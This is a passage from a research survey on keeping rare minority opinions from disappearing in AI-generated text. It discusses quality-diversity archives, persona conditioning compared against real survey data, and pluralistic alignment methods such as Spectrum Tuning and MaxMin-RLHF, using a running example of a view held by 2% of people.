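An archive protects only the differences that its axes measure. Suppose the axis is how high a tax should be, and a few people want to replace that tax with a tax on land. Their view would go in the cell for "abolish it" or "keep it the same" and would have to outscore the ordinary statements there, just as it would in best-of-n selection. Bradley and colleagues saw a similar problem in their story experiments. When the axis was whether a spy or a politician was the hero, many stories included little about how the two characters interacted.

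Sorting mistakes can remove a view even when it has its own cell. Suppose a model states A 60% of the time and the judge wrongly puts 5% of those statements in D's cell. Then 3% of all new texts are misplaced statements of A, and 100 texts have a 95% chance of including at least one. If a misplaced statement scores higher than the real statement of D, it takes the cell, and the archive still appears to contain four views. A longer search makes this more likely, because one high-scoring mistake is enough. QDAIF's judge disagreed with the human label in 18% of cases where both human raters agreed, so sorting errors of this size are realistic.

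A judge that simply scores statements of D too low does less harm at first, because those statements compete only with each other. But its scores still determine which of them is kept, and it may favor the mildest version. Bradley and colleagues suggest using several different judging models, which may make different errors. This helps less if all the models share a bias against D.

The model that writes the mutations can also miss some kinds of solution. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested this in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Its archive sorted programs by how much memory they touched and by a combination of their length and lifespan. With nearly the same total number of model calls, one model alone filled 63.0% of the cells, and four copies of one model filled 59.0%. Four different models, which shared their best programs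 after each round, filled 80.6%. The result suggests that some cells stay empty because one model rarely writes programs that belong there, rather than because the search is too short. However, it comes from a single game, and different models might all lack the same minority view.

### Archives without a fixed grid

Adding axes gives more views their own cells, but the grid soon becomes unmanageable. Ten axes with five ranges each produce almost ten million cells. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, remove the cells and treat each solution as a light. Its brightness is its quality, and its effect fades with distance. Their algorithm, SQUAD, maximizes an approximation of the total light:

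Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖²/γ²).

Here fᵢ is the quality of solution i, bᵢ is its position on the axes, and γ sets the distance over which solutions repel one another. The second sum runs over every pair of solutions. Two identical statements of A, each with quality 0.90, contribute 0.90 in total, because the penalty cancels one of them. Replacing one with a distant statement of D with quality 0.55 raises the total to 1.45.

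D is less secure when it lies close to A. If the distance between them is less than about half of γ, removing D raises the total, whereas a separate cell would have protected it. SQUAD still needs someone to define the axes. It also needs quality and position to change smoothly as the solution changes, which is difficult to arrange with text. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested it on a mathematical function and on images.

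Other methods learn the axes from data instead of relying on a designer's list, but the largest differences in a dataset may have little to do with rare views. Principal component analysis, a common way to reduce many measurements to a few, can therefore lose a rare view. If every answer in the running example has a yes-or-no measurement for each view, the first two components contain about 95% of the variation. The third, which mainly separates D from everything else, contains less than 5%. A system that keeps only enough components to cover 90% of the variation would drop the third.

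*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) uses a language model instead of axes to judge novelty. The system recommends items such as books or companies to buy, with a reason for each. It uses embeddings to find the three archive entries most similar to a new one, then asks a language model whether the new entry is novel. If so, the system adds it regardless of quality. Otherwise, the entry must beat its nearest neighbor in a blind comparison. The judge comes from a different model family than the writer, to reduce bias toward its own style.

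This approach could suit opinions, since a model that reads two statements can detect that they take opposite sides even if their embeddings are close. The approach would also admit views that nobody anticipated. But what counts as a different view now depends on the judge, and it may rate a distinction as trivial when it matters greatly to D's supporters.

For opinions, it may be simpler to base the cells on a survey, with one cell for each position respondents gave and a separate list for texts that fit none of them. None of these studies tried this, and it would protect D only if the survey included some of D's supporters.

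## Persona and perspective conditioning

An archive can preserve a view only after the model has written it. One way to get a model to write a view is to prompt it with a persona, a description of someone who might hold that view.

### How a persona changes the answers

In a language model's training data, a farmer's remarks about a tax probably differ on average from a nurse's, so naming the speaker changes the probabilities of the words that follow. If p(y | x) is the probability of answer y to question x, a persona s replaces it with p(y | x, s). With a faithful model, averaging over personas would return the population's views:

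P(y) = Σ w_s p(y | x, s),

where w_s is the share of people who fit persona s.

In the running example, suppose that 10% of people are farmers and 10% of farmers hold D, so farmers make up half of D's supporters. If a model with a farmer persona answered as farmers do, it would need 29 draws for a 95% chance of stating D at least once, compared with 149 draws from the whole population. But if the model gives each persona's most typical answer, and A is the most common view in every occupation, every persona will state A, and adding more personas will never produce D.

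Developers use several kinds of description:

- an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher"
- a demographic profile, with attributes such as age, sex, education and region
- a biography, which adds a life story, values and daily routines
- an interview-based profile, which contains a real person's own account of their life and opinions
- an instruction to argue from a particular value or stance

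Only the instruction always names the position. With the other kinds, the model usually has to guess what such a person would think.

In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024), Ge, Chan and colleagues generated synthetic data using Persona Hub, a collection of a billion personas that they derived automatically from web text. Pairing one request with many personas produces many different outputs. For example, a request for a mathematics problem might produce a question about doses when paired with a nurse persona and one about animal feed when paired with a farmer. This variety is useful in a mathematics dataset, but a billion personas could still express only a handful of opinions.

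### How much detail a persona needs

Richer personas are often combined with more elaborate forms of discussion, which makes it hard to know which of the two produces the variety. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) varied them separately, posing 100 open-ended questions from WildChat users to seven models from seven providers. The questions covered subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems.

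Yao compared five levels of persona detail: no persona; one sentence naming an occupation; a basic profile with name, age, race, gender and location; a profile of about 60 words that added items such as income, religion and politics; and a biography of about 150 words. The same 20 imaginary people appeared at every level above the first. Yao also compared three formats. In single calls, each persona answered once. In multi-turn self-prompting, each persona answered and then responded to neutral follow-up questions, for three rounds in all. In group discussion, five personas talked for three rounds and could read everything said so far.

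Another model extracted the separate opinions from each answer, so that greetings and expressions of agreement would not count. Yao then measured the average distance between the opinions' embeddings and counted the clusters of similar opinions in sets of equal size.

The single sentence about an occupation produced most of the total gain in diversity on most models. Adding basic demographics did not reliably help, and it reduced the average distance on three of the seven models. Expanding the basic profile to 60 words added almost nothing, while the biography raised diversity slightly on all seven models. In a small blind comparison, people judged the occupation answer broader 38% of the time and the basic-profile answer broader 29% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yao suggests that demographic details may push a model toward stereotypes, but the basic profile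 added several attributes at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, telling the model to consider diverse perspectives, and mentioning demographic categories without describing anyone all had negligible effects. Assigning personality types produced about 37% of the gain from assigning occupations. A similar diversity instruction did widen the range of values in the Community Alignment study, probably because the model there wrote four answers together and could make them differ, whereas Yao sent the instruction with separate requests.

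The effect of personas on the number of opinion categories depended heavily on the format:

| Format | Increase in average distance, no persona to biography | Increase in opinion categories |
|---|---|---|
| Single calls | 13.6% | 46% |
| Multi-turn self-prompting | 11.5% | 82% |
| Group discussion | 11.9% | 15% |

Follow-up questions let each persona develop its differences, while personas that could read one another's responses tended to converge. The discussions also had only five personas, compared with 20 in the other formats, which may explain some of the gap.

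Adding more personas increased diversity more than making them longer. When Yao divided the 20 personas into four groups, 59% to 82% of one group's opinion clusters had no close match in another group. Some of this difference is due to chance, since about 30% of clusters had no close match even between two random halves of the answers generated without personas.

These results concern only breadth. Yao did not compare the opinions with those of any real population, and an opinion that nobody holds would raise both scores. The main score is mean pairwise distance, which Su and colleagues advise against, and embeddings can place opposite stances close together. The experiment is good evidence that one sentence about a job makes a model express more varied opinions, but it did not test whether farmers or teachers would express them.

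### Personas compared with real survey answers

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested persona conditioning with 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, played each persona and chose between two positions on eight policy questions from national surveys. Within demographic groups, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the share of survey respondents choosing it by an average of 29 percentage points.

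Some opinions held by large minorities in the survey nearly disappeared among the 640 simulated citizens. When asked whether to promote flexible work for parents or raise parental-leave benefits, practically all the personas chose flexible work. In the survey, 61% chose flexible work and 39% chose higher benefits.

Longer descriptions did not solve the problem:

| What the model received | Average gap from the survey, in percentage points |
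|---|---|
| No persona | 41 |
| "You are a Korean citizen" | 39 |
| Demographic attributes | 30 |
| Demographic attributes and a life story | 31 |

The life stories changed answers without making them more accurate overall. When asked which climate technology to support, 76% of the purely demographic personas chose renewable energy over recycling and waste management. Adding life stories cut this share to 12%, compared with 51% in the survey.

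The personas also disagreed less within groups than people do. In one test, Jang and colleagues used the original questionnaires, which asked for a first and second choice from a longer list. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two people matched in the same way.

Differences between groups were no more reliable. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group favoring a position more than another, the personas matched the direction in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in 10. Weighting the personas to match the survey's demographics barely changed the results, because it corrects the proportions of young or educated personas but not the opinions the model gives them. None of the six models tested matched the direction in a majority of the comparisons.

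Personas based on real people also reproduced those people's opinions poorly. In one test, 498 personas were built from records of a 2017 poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, using each respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Of the real participants who took a side, 57% wanted to resume construction. The figure for the personas ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model.

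*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) found no clear overall benefit from giving two small open models eight demographic attributes to simulate US survey respondents. Answers to most questions changed little, and the distortions fell disproportionately on a few questions and on underrepresented subgroups. An average across all respondents could easily hide these distortions.

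### Why similar personas agree too much

People who share a profile still disagree, for reasons the profile leaves out. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how much of this disagreement remains when models answer in people's place. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini profiles of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each profile listed the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and their answers on 21 personal values. The models then answered 15 other questions as that person.

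Their main measure is

R² × Var(model's answers) / Var(people's answers),

where R² is the share of the variation in the model's answers that the profile predicts. For people themselves, the result was 0.19. It was 0.62 for Gemini and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini, so the profile shaped the models' answers far more than it shaped the real ones. The variation that the profile did not predict was 0.81 for people but only 0.26 and 0.15 for the models. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination.

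Persona conditioning reduces variation within groups and can exaggerate the differences between them. In both models, persona-driven variation in answers about whether children should learn obedience was more than five times the human level. How much the persona valued following rules accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers. This is a reasonable way to guess a typical rule-follower's answer, but it leaves little room for rule-followers who want children to question authority.

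Asking the same persona a question repeatedly recovers little of the variation among people that their profiles don't explain. When GPT-5-mini answered each question three times for 1,000 personas, the variation between its answers was only 12% of that unexplained variation. Withholding the three most influential profile attributes for each question reduced diversity further, raising the most common answer's average share from 45% to 55%.

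This can nearly eliminate an unpopular answer. In one survey question, 20.1% of real respondents said they were "not at all interested" in politics, but models playing those same people gave that answer only 0.1% of the time. On this question at least, the models behaved more like a farmer persona that always states A than like a sample of farmers.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a Dutch panel, using three newer models. They built personas from people's background and earlier answers, then used them to predict the same people's later answers. The predictions were most accurate for people with common answer patterns and least accurate for those with rare ones. Minority opinions can be spread evenly across demographic groups. Here, accuracy varied little by gender, age or household stage,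 so a check of those groups would have missed the problem.

The best reason to keep using personas comes from the same study. With GPT-5.4, personas built from the most relevant of each person's earlier answers cut the average distance from the real answer distributions from 0.53 to 0.31 (zero is a perfect match). Personas can therefore better match how common each view is overall, while still being least accurate for the people whose views are most at risk of being lost.

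### The case against fixed personas

*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) argues that the problem with personas is that they treat identity as a fixed attribute. In its example, a city tests a flood warning on simulated residents. A real resident may ignore a text message from the city but leave at once when a neighbor knocks. If the persona includes "distrusts authorities", the model may predict that no warning will work, and if the persona omits it, the model may predict that every warning will.

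Harry and Feng write a person's behavior as

Y = f(τ, I, X) + ε.

Here τ is the person's stable traits, X is the situation, I is the identity that the situation brings out (such as parent or employee), and ε is noise. Δ is the part of the person's reaction that is specific to them in that situation, rather than typical of people like them.

However large the model, a system with a fixed persona π can respond only through some function g(π, X), plus random noise. The proof that this response cannot track Δ relies on two main assumptions: that whoever wrote the persona has no information about Δ beyond the person's identity state and demographics, and that the situations in which the person appears reveal nothing about Δ. Under these assumptions, the covariance between the system's person-specific response and Δ is exactly zero.

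If the assumptions hold only roughly, the covariance can be at most

4M² √((ε₁ + ε₂)/2),

where M is the largest possible size of either response, and ε₁ and ε₂ measure how much information about Δ leaks through the persona and the choice of situation.

The argument depends almost entirely on its assumption about the persona. A fixed profile could state that a resident ignores official messages but trusts the neighbors, and a model could act on that. Harry and Feng accept that a persona built from someone's own responses across situations would violate the assumption. The bound also weakens quickly as the leaks grow. The covariance can never exceed M², so the formula rules out nothing once the leaks total 0.125 nats (about 0.18 bits), less than a fifth of the information in an evenly split yes-or-no question. The argument is therefore strong against short demographic profiles but much weaker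 against long interviews.

The researchers also tested letting each situation select an identity for the model to act out. Among 1,667 Reddit users, stable differences between people explained about 1% of the variation in personality scores across posts. With fixed personas, stable differences explained 91%, or 80% when the prompt also mentioned the setting. Selecting identities by situation lowered this to 29%. But none of the systems captured much of what was specific to each person, with average correlations of 0.026 or less.

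A second test compared simulated reactions to medical-trial advertisements with six published effects. One fixed-persona prompt matched the direction of five effects, but it matched none after a single sentence about the advertisement's theme was added. The researchers' own design matched two. The theory identifies a real problem, but the proposed replacement has not yet solved it.

A model can still list view D despite these limitations. They matter more when a persona has to react to new arguments, since D's supporters might listen to a neighbor but dismiss the same point from an official.

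### Building personas from interviews

If the profile leaves out what makes people differ, an obvious reply is to ask them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to play the participants. It reports how often the model matched their answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll, after the researchers removed questions that overlapped with the model's input:

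| What the model received | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Demographic attributes | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and survey answers | 72.8% |

Demographic personas matched people's answers 60.4% of the time. When people answered again two weeks later, they gave the same answers 79.5% of the time. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have scored 59.3% while removing every minority view, so the personas' score isn't evidence that they preserve minority views.

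Using the interviews and survey answers together restored some of the missing disagreement, raising the spread of answers to 87% of the human level, from 70% with demographic personas. Stereotyping also declined. Personas based on a paragraph the person wrote about themselves agreed 15.6 percentage points more with a purely demographic guess than with the person. Personas based on interviews and survey answers agreed 3.6 points more with the person than with the guess.

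These large improvements address much of the criticism of thin profiles. They don't fully address Harry and Feng's objection, because a survey puts everyone in much the same situation. In games with real money at stake, where behavior depends more on the situation, the richer personas were no more accurate than the demographic ones.

The greatest advantage of interviews for capturing minority views is that the views come from people instead of the model's guesses. Among 1,052 randomly chosen participants, about 21 would hold D. Interviews are expensive, at $60 per participant including the first round of surveys, but they may not need to last two hours. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A project that wants rare views might do better with shorter interviews of more people, since raising the sample from 100 people to 500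 cuts the chance of missing D from 13% to about 0.004%.

### Adding identity inside the model

Another response is to stop relying on the prompt alone. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, examined the hidden states (the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer) for 500 simulated people. The states spread apart in the middle layers and bunched together again in the higher ones. The researchers concluded that the influence of a written persona fades before the model produces its answer.

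Their method builds a vector for each demographic value, such as "retired". The model answers a set of questions while playing retired people, and the researchers average its hidden states. They then subtract the average over all employment categories, which leaves the direction associated with being retired. During generation, the software changes a hidden state h to

h + d + ε,

where d is the identity vector and ε is a small amount of random noise, so that two people with the same profile do not always respond alike. The software adds different attributes at different layers. It also translates each prompt into a randomly chosen language and adds a vector learned from text in that language, as a rough stand-in for cultural values.

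Wang and colleagues report that the method made several open models' answers to the World Values Survey more diverse and closer to human distributions. This is promising for prevalence, but interviews do more for fidelity. The identity vectors come from the model's own role-play, so they can carry its stereotypes. The noise creates differences between simulated people who share a profile, but it doesn't represent the reasons real people disagree, and it is no more likely to produce a good statement of D than a confused statement of A. The method also requires access to the model's internal states, which commercial providers rarely allow.

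### Telling the model which view to argue

A developer who already knows that a position exists can tell a model to argue for it. Jang and colleagues tested whether personas keep their assigned positions by putting six in a discussion, three on each side. When the prompts did not restate the starting positions, about half the personas changed sides within three rounds. Discussions reached nearly the same outcome when each persona could read only its own earlier turns, so much of the change did not depend on other personas' arguments. Restating a persona's position in one line sharply reduced switching in all six models.

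With direct instructions, a developer can choose how many personas argue for D, such as one in 50 or one in four, and can use reminders to keep them from drifting to A. A reminder may also stop a persona from responding to a good objection, so D's presence in the final round would not show that it had withstood criticism. In the nuclear poll, giving each persona its respondent's actual answer brought the final totals closer to the real ones, mostly because the personas took the side they were told to take.

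The instruction gives the model a position, but the model has to generate the reasons. Jang and colleagues found that personas nearly doubled their number of distinct reasons during a discussion, but the study had no record of people's own arguments for comparison. D's supporters would still need to judge whether they recognize the case made for them. Steerable pluralism, one of the main approaches to pluralistic alignment, aims to get a model to represent a requested perspective faithfully.

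## Pluralistic alignment methods

Pluralistic alignment aims to make models serve people with different values, instead of fitting the models to one average preference. Many of its methods start from answers that people have given, so they address whose views survive more directly than entropy bonuses or archives do. But researchers use the term for three goals, and a model can achieve one of them and still lose view D.

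### Three targets

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism that a model can aim for. A model with Overton pluralism presents all reasonable answers to a question. A model with steerable pluralism answers faithfully from a perspective the user names, such as a religion, political school or value. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

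In the running example, the three targets treat D, which 2% of people hold, very differently:

| Target | What a successful model does | When D appears |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | States A, B, C and D in one response | Every time, if D counts as reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers as a supporter of the named view | When someone asks for it |
| Distributional | Gives one view at a time, in proportion to its support | In 2% of answers |

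A model can meet one target and still miss the others. Listing all four views in every response doesn't show how common each view is, and a model that does this may write a poor case for D when asked for a full one. A model that argues well for D on request may still give A to everyone who doesn't ask for D. A model that matches the population's shares exactly will seldom show D to someone who asks only once.

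Overton pluralism seems to protect D best, but this depends on how "reasonable" is defined. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They suggest a minimum level of support as one way to apply this. A 5% threshold would exclude D, and a model that gave only A, B and C would get a perfect score. Without a threshold, a model may present a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one. Stating how much support each view has would reduce this problem, though Sorensen and colleagues note that models were bad at this in 2024.

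The other two targets also require someone to make a choice. For steerable pluralism, a developer has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt. For distributional pluralism, the developer has to choose a population for the model to match, which is hard for a chatbot with users all over the world. The model will then reproduce harmful opinions as often as they occur in that population.

### Training a model to cover the range

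Fu and colleagues use their rule for matching statements, described earlier, as a reward for Overton pluralism. Their data come from ValuePrism, a collection of 218,000 everyday situations with perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. After removing duplicates, they had another model add perspectives until every situation had at least five.

Training has two stages. The model first learns from 16,000 examples to write a list of perspectives followed by a summary. Reinforcement learning on 12,000 situations then rewards each response with

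R = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format.

Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the list matches, uniqueness is the share of the list that is not repetition, and format adds at most 0.2 for a correct layout. This is a simplification, because the two weights are actually applied in steps. Suppose the reference perspectives are A, B, C and D, and the model lists A, a rewording of A, B and C. Coverage and uniqueness are both 0.75, and the reward is 1.35 before the format score is added. Replacing the rewording with D raises it to 1.8. Adding D raises the reward exactly as much as adding A would, however few people hold D, whereas ordinary preference training penalizes D if most raters dislike it.

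Both terms of the reward matter. When the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model without the uniqueness term, coverage barely changed, but responses kept getting longer and more repetitive. When they gave the two terms equal weight, the coverage score on situations with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

The table compares the trained version of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, with three alternatives. The first column shows the average probability, as estimated by a separate language model, that the response implies the reference perspectives. The second shows scores from an automated version of OvertonBench, the test in which people rate whether an answer represents their view. Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the human raters and the researchers adjusted the procedure, so these scores are not comparable with those from human raters.

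| Model | Reference perspectives | Automated OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after Overton training, no special prompt | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism (several models combined) | 39.2 | 0.389 |

The trained model easily beat GPT-5.4 on situations like those it had trained on, but scored slightly lower on OvertonBench. Some of that lead therefore probably comes from familiarity with the kind of perspective in ValuePrism. The improvement over the same model with a prompt is more convincing, because it held up on questions from other sources.

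The method's weak point for minority views is that a language model wrote the reference perspectives. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these may lean toward the values of majority groups. If a view is missing from the references, a response that states it gets no coverage reward for doing so. Replacing the references with views collected from people would fix this, and the method allows it.

### How much of the range current models cover

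The human results for OvertonBench remain low. In June 2026, the project page of Poole-Dayan and colleagues still listed the same eight models and scores (0.35 to 0.41). An answer that satisfied only one group of like-minded people on every question would score 0.169, which implies about six groups per question. The models' answers satisfied a little over two of the six.

The models' answers did not always satisfy the largest group either. An answer that represented only that group would get a size-weighted score of 0.524, and seven of the eight models scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that members of a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes a high average rating harder to reach. If that is right, a low score partly reflects differences that the clustering missed within groups.

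No model was best on every subject. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score on the 15 political questions, but the lowest size-weighted score on the 45 questions about work, religion, family and other values. A developer who picks a model for its coverage of politics can't assume that it will cover other subjects equally well.

An answer can also mention everything people care about without stating any view they hold. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) split human book reviews into aspects and into perspectives, which are combinations of aspects that occur together in a review. With persona prompts, Gemini 2.5's reviews included 98% of the groups of aspects in the human reviews. Every model covered a considerably smaller share of the perspectives. For example, supporters of D might care about fairness and economic growth, as supporters of A do, but connect the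 two differently. An answer that only listed those considerations would not state D.

### Answering from a named perspective

In 2024, Feng and colleagues built Modular Pluralism, an early system for steerable pluralism. It pairs a large main model with a pool of small community models, each trained on text from a particular community or outlook. The community models comment on the user's question. For an Overton answer, the main model summarizes all the comments. For a steerable answer, it selects the comment that best fits the requested perspective and bases its reply on that comment. For a distributional answer, the system takes a weighted average of the answers' probabilities.

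With this design, a developer can easily add a missing view, such as D, by training one more small model on writing by its supporters, without changing the other models. But somebody has to notice that D is missing, because changing the weights of the other models cannot restore it. If all models get equal weight, the weight of each view depends on how the developer divides up the views. With one model each for A, B, C and D, A gets a quarter of the weight, but splitting A's supporters between two models raises this to two fifths, even though nobody has changed their mind. Weights based on population shares avoid that problem, but Jo (2026) objects in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that using them means assuming each community model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

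Tests of the system provide little evidence of whether it represents a requested view faithfully. The original evaluation and VITAL, a 2025 benchmark of health questions, both checked whether answers implied values from a fixed list, and asked judges which of two answers was more pluralistic. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that such a comparison can't show how many of the existing views an answer covers. Fu and colleagues later rebuilt the system with six community models and a newer main model. As the table above shows, the rebuilt version matched GPT-5.4 on the reference perspectives and scored lower on OvertonBench. Those results are for its Overton answers. A simpler setup, a single model with a good prompt, may now do as well.

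A better test of steering asks whether the instruction moves the model toward the people it names. Wu and Bodhwani propose

Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_s, P_H),

where P₀ is the model's ordinary distribution of answers, P_s its distribution after the instruction, P_H the distribution among the people in question, and D a measure of distance. Suppose that 10% of farmers hold view D. A model never gives D by default, but gives it 60% of the time when told to answer as a farmer. Using total variation distance, and counting only whether an answer is D, the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.5, so Δ is −0.4. The model responds strongly to the instruction, and the result is a stereotype.

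Steering can also make a model express a value too strongly. A person may value tradition a little, and a model that can only express strong support for tradition misrepresents them. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures whether models can express a value at a requested intensity. Direct ratings by language models were too unstable for this. For 48% of texts, different models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. When the models instead compared texts with one another, disagreement fell to 29%, which is still high.

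Across ten models, Kim and colleagues found that control was uneven, and that strongly weighted values tended to dominate when a request combined several. Profiles of people's values helped predict their survey answers. For one model, Phi-4, accuracy on questions grouped by religion rose from 44.5% to 57.4%. This is real progress, but the model still got more than two in five answers wrong, so its output should not be used to represent D's supporters unless they review it.

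### Matching population shares

Post-training makes distributional pluralism harder because it concentrates probability on a few answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual instruction training with training on examples that have many valid answers. The data cover over 90 tasks from more than 40 sources, including opinion surveys, individual preferences, poems and random draws from known distributions.

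Each training example starts with a description of the task, followed by a series of answers from the same source in random order, each preceded by its question where needed. The model is trained to predict only the answers. Before the first answer, it has only the description to go on, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers that could follow. After that, it can use the earlier answers to infer whose opinions or what kind of text it is predicting. A fifth of the examples have no description, and in those the first answer doesn't count toward the loss.

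The loss is cross-entropy, which for a single question is

L = −Σ P(y) log Q(y),

where P is the distribution of answers in the data and Q is the model's. It is lowest when Q equals P. In the running example, a model with the correct shares has a loss of 0.95. The sharpened model from earlier, which gives D only 0.09% of the time, has a loss of 1.11, and a model that gives D no probability at all has an infinite loss. Reward maximization has no such safeguard, since it can drop an answer completely if another one scores higher.

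The researchers tested three model families on seven datasets kept out of training, including GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey answers from many countries. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of the models' answers and people's answers. This is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, and zero means they match exactly.

| Model | Pretrained | Ordinary instruction training | Spectrum Tuning |
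|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across 21 combinations of model and dataset, Spectrum Tuning was better than the pretrained model in ten, equal in ten and worse in one. Ordinary instruction training was worse on average than pretraining for every dataset. But the pretrained models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, compared with over 90% after Spectrum Tuning.

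These divergences are still too large to show that rare views survive. In the running example, D has almost disappeared from the sharpened distribution, yet the divergence from the true shares is only 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the base of the logarithm. A model with a divergence of 0.077 could easily have lost an answer as rare as D. The study did not report rare answers separately.

Spectrum Tuning also increased variety more generally. On 22 tasks with many correct answers, models given only a task description produced an average of 36.7 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 11.7 for instruction-trained models and 5.8 for pretrained models. The experiments also tested steering, in which a model sees examples of answers from one source, often a single person, and predicts further answers. Instruction-trained models did this significantly worse than pretrained ones in 35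 of 76 comparisons and better in seven. Spectrum Tuning mostly preserved the pretrained models' ability but did not improve on it. The tuned models did worse than instruction-trained ones on general tests and often ignored requests such as "in five words".

Jo tested a simpler version of the same idea by fine-tuning a Llama model with one billion parameters on OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. The training target for each question was the full distribution of respondents' answers. For example, when asked how much priority the federal government should give to education spending, 53.8% of respondents said top priority and 3.9% said it should not be done, and the model was trained to match both figures.

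The mean Wasserstein distance from the real answers was 0.22 before training, and 0.13 afterward on questions the model had not seen. Choosing the best single temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17. Choosing a separate temperature for each question gave 0.11, but that requires knowing the answers in advance. Training on one topic also brought the model closer to public opinion on nearly every other topic. For example, training on questions about politics helped with questions about trust in institutions. This matters because the training is useful mainly for questions that no survey has asked.

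The side effects were hard to predict. The OpinionQA model did worse on a general-knowledge test. Jo trained a separate copy on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess the most common replies to a survey of 100 people. That copy improved on the general-knowledge test but lost much of its creative ability. It told the first half of a joke and stopped, and about one in three of its stories broke off early, probably because it had learned from the training data to stop after a word or two. Larger models might be less affected, but anyone who tunes a model on survey answers should check its longer writing before using it to explain a view.

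*Family Feud* is also the harder test of coverage, because the model has to come up with the answers itself. Before training, it gave none of the respondents' answers to about 30% of the questions. After training, it still gave none for 20% of the new questions. A multiple-choice survey can't detect this kind of failure because it lists the options. The model can match every published share without ever producing an answer that the survey left out.

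### Protecting the worst-served group

Training on pooled preferences maximizes average satisfaction, and a small group hardly affects an average. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead maximizes the reward of whichever group is worst off:

max over π of min over g of E_π[r_g(y)].

Here r_g(y) is group g's reward for answer y, and π is the model's distribution over answers. The penalty for departing from the reference model is left out.

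Suppose 90% of the population gives answer X a reward of 1 and answer Y a reward of 0, and the other 10% does the opposite. If the model gives X with probability p, the average reward is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1, where the minority's reward is 0. The max-min rule instead maximizes the smaller of the two groups' average rewards, p and 1 − p, so the model gives each answer half the time.

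If the options also include a bland compromise, Z, that both groups rate at 0.6, averaging still chooses X. The max-min rule switches entirely to Z, because 0.6 is better for the worst-off group than 0.5.

| Rule | Share of X | Share of Y | Share of Z | Majority's reward | Minority's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, with or without Z | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Max-min, without Z | 50% | 50% | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
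| Max-min, with Z | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the last row, the minority is better off, but both its own answer and the majority's have disappeared. Wu and Bodhwani point out more generally that raising the worst-off group's satisfaction need not preserve disagreement. Without a compromise answer, the rule overrepresents the minority, giving a view with 10% support half of the answers. MaxMin-RLHF therefore suits a model that must give everyone the same answer and should not ignore anyone, but it is a poor way to record what people think. It also protects only groups that the reward learning has separated. If D's 2% are in the same group as C's 8%, the group's reward will mostly reflect C.

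Pooled comparisons can even hide the existence of a minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, labeled a to f, that users rank by voting on pairs. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In another, ten equal groups each have a different ranking, but all put f fourth. Both populations produce the same vote totals for every pair, so the standard statistical model gives both the same ranking, with a first and f last. If users try only the top three models, everyone in the second population finds their favorite, but 40% of the first population find only the three they like least. No method that receives only the pooled votes can distinguish these populations, so training data should record who gave each answer.

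### Which combinations have evidence

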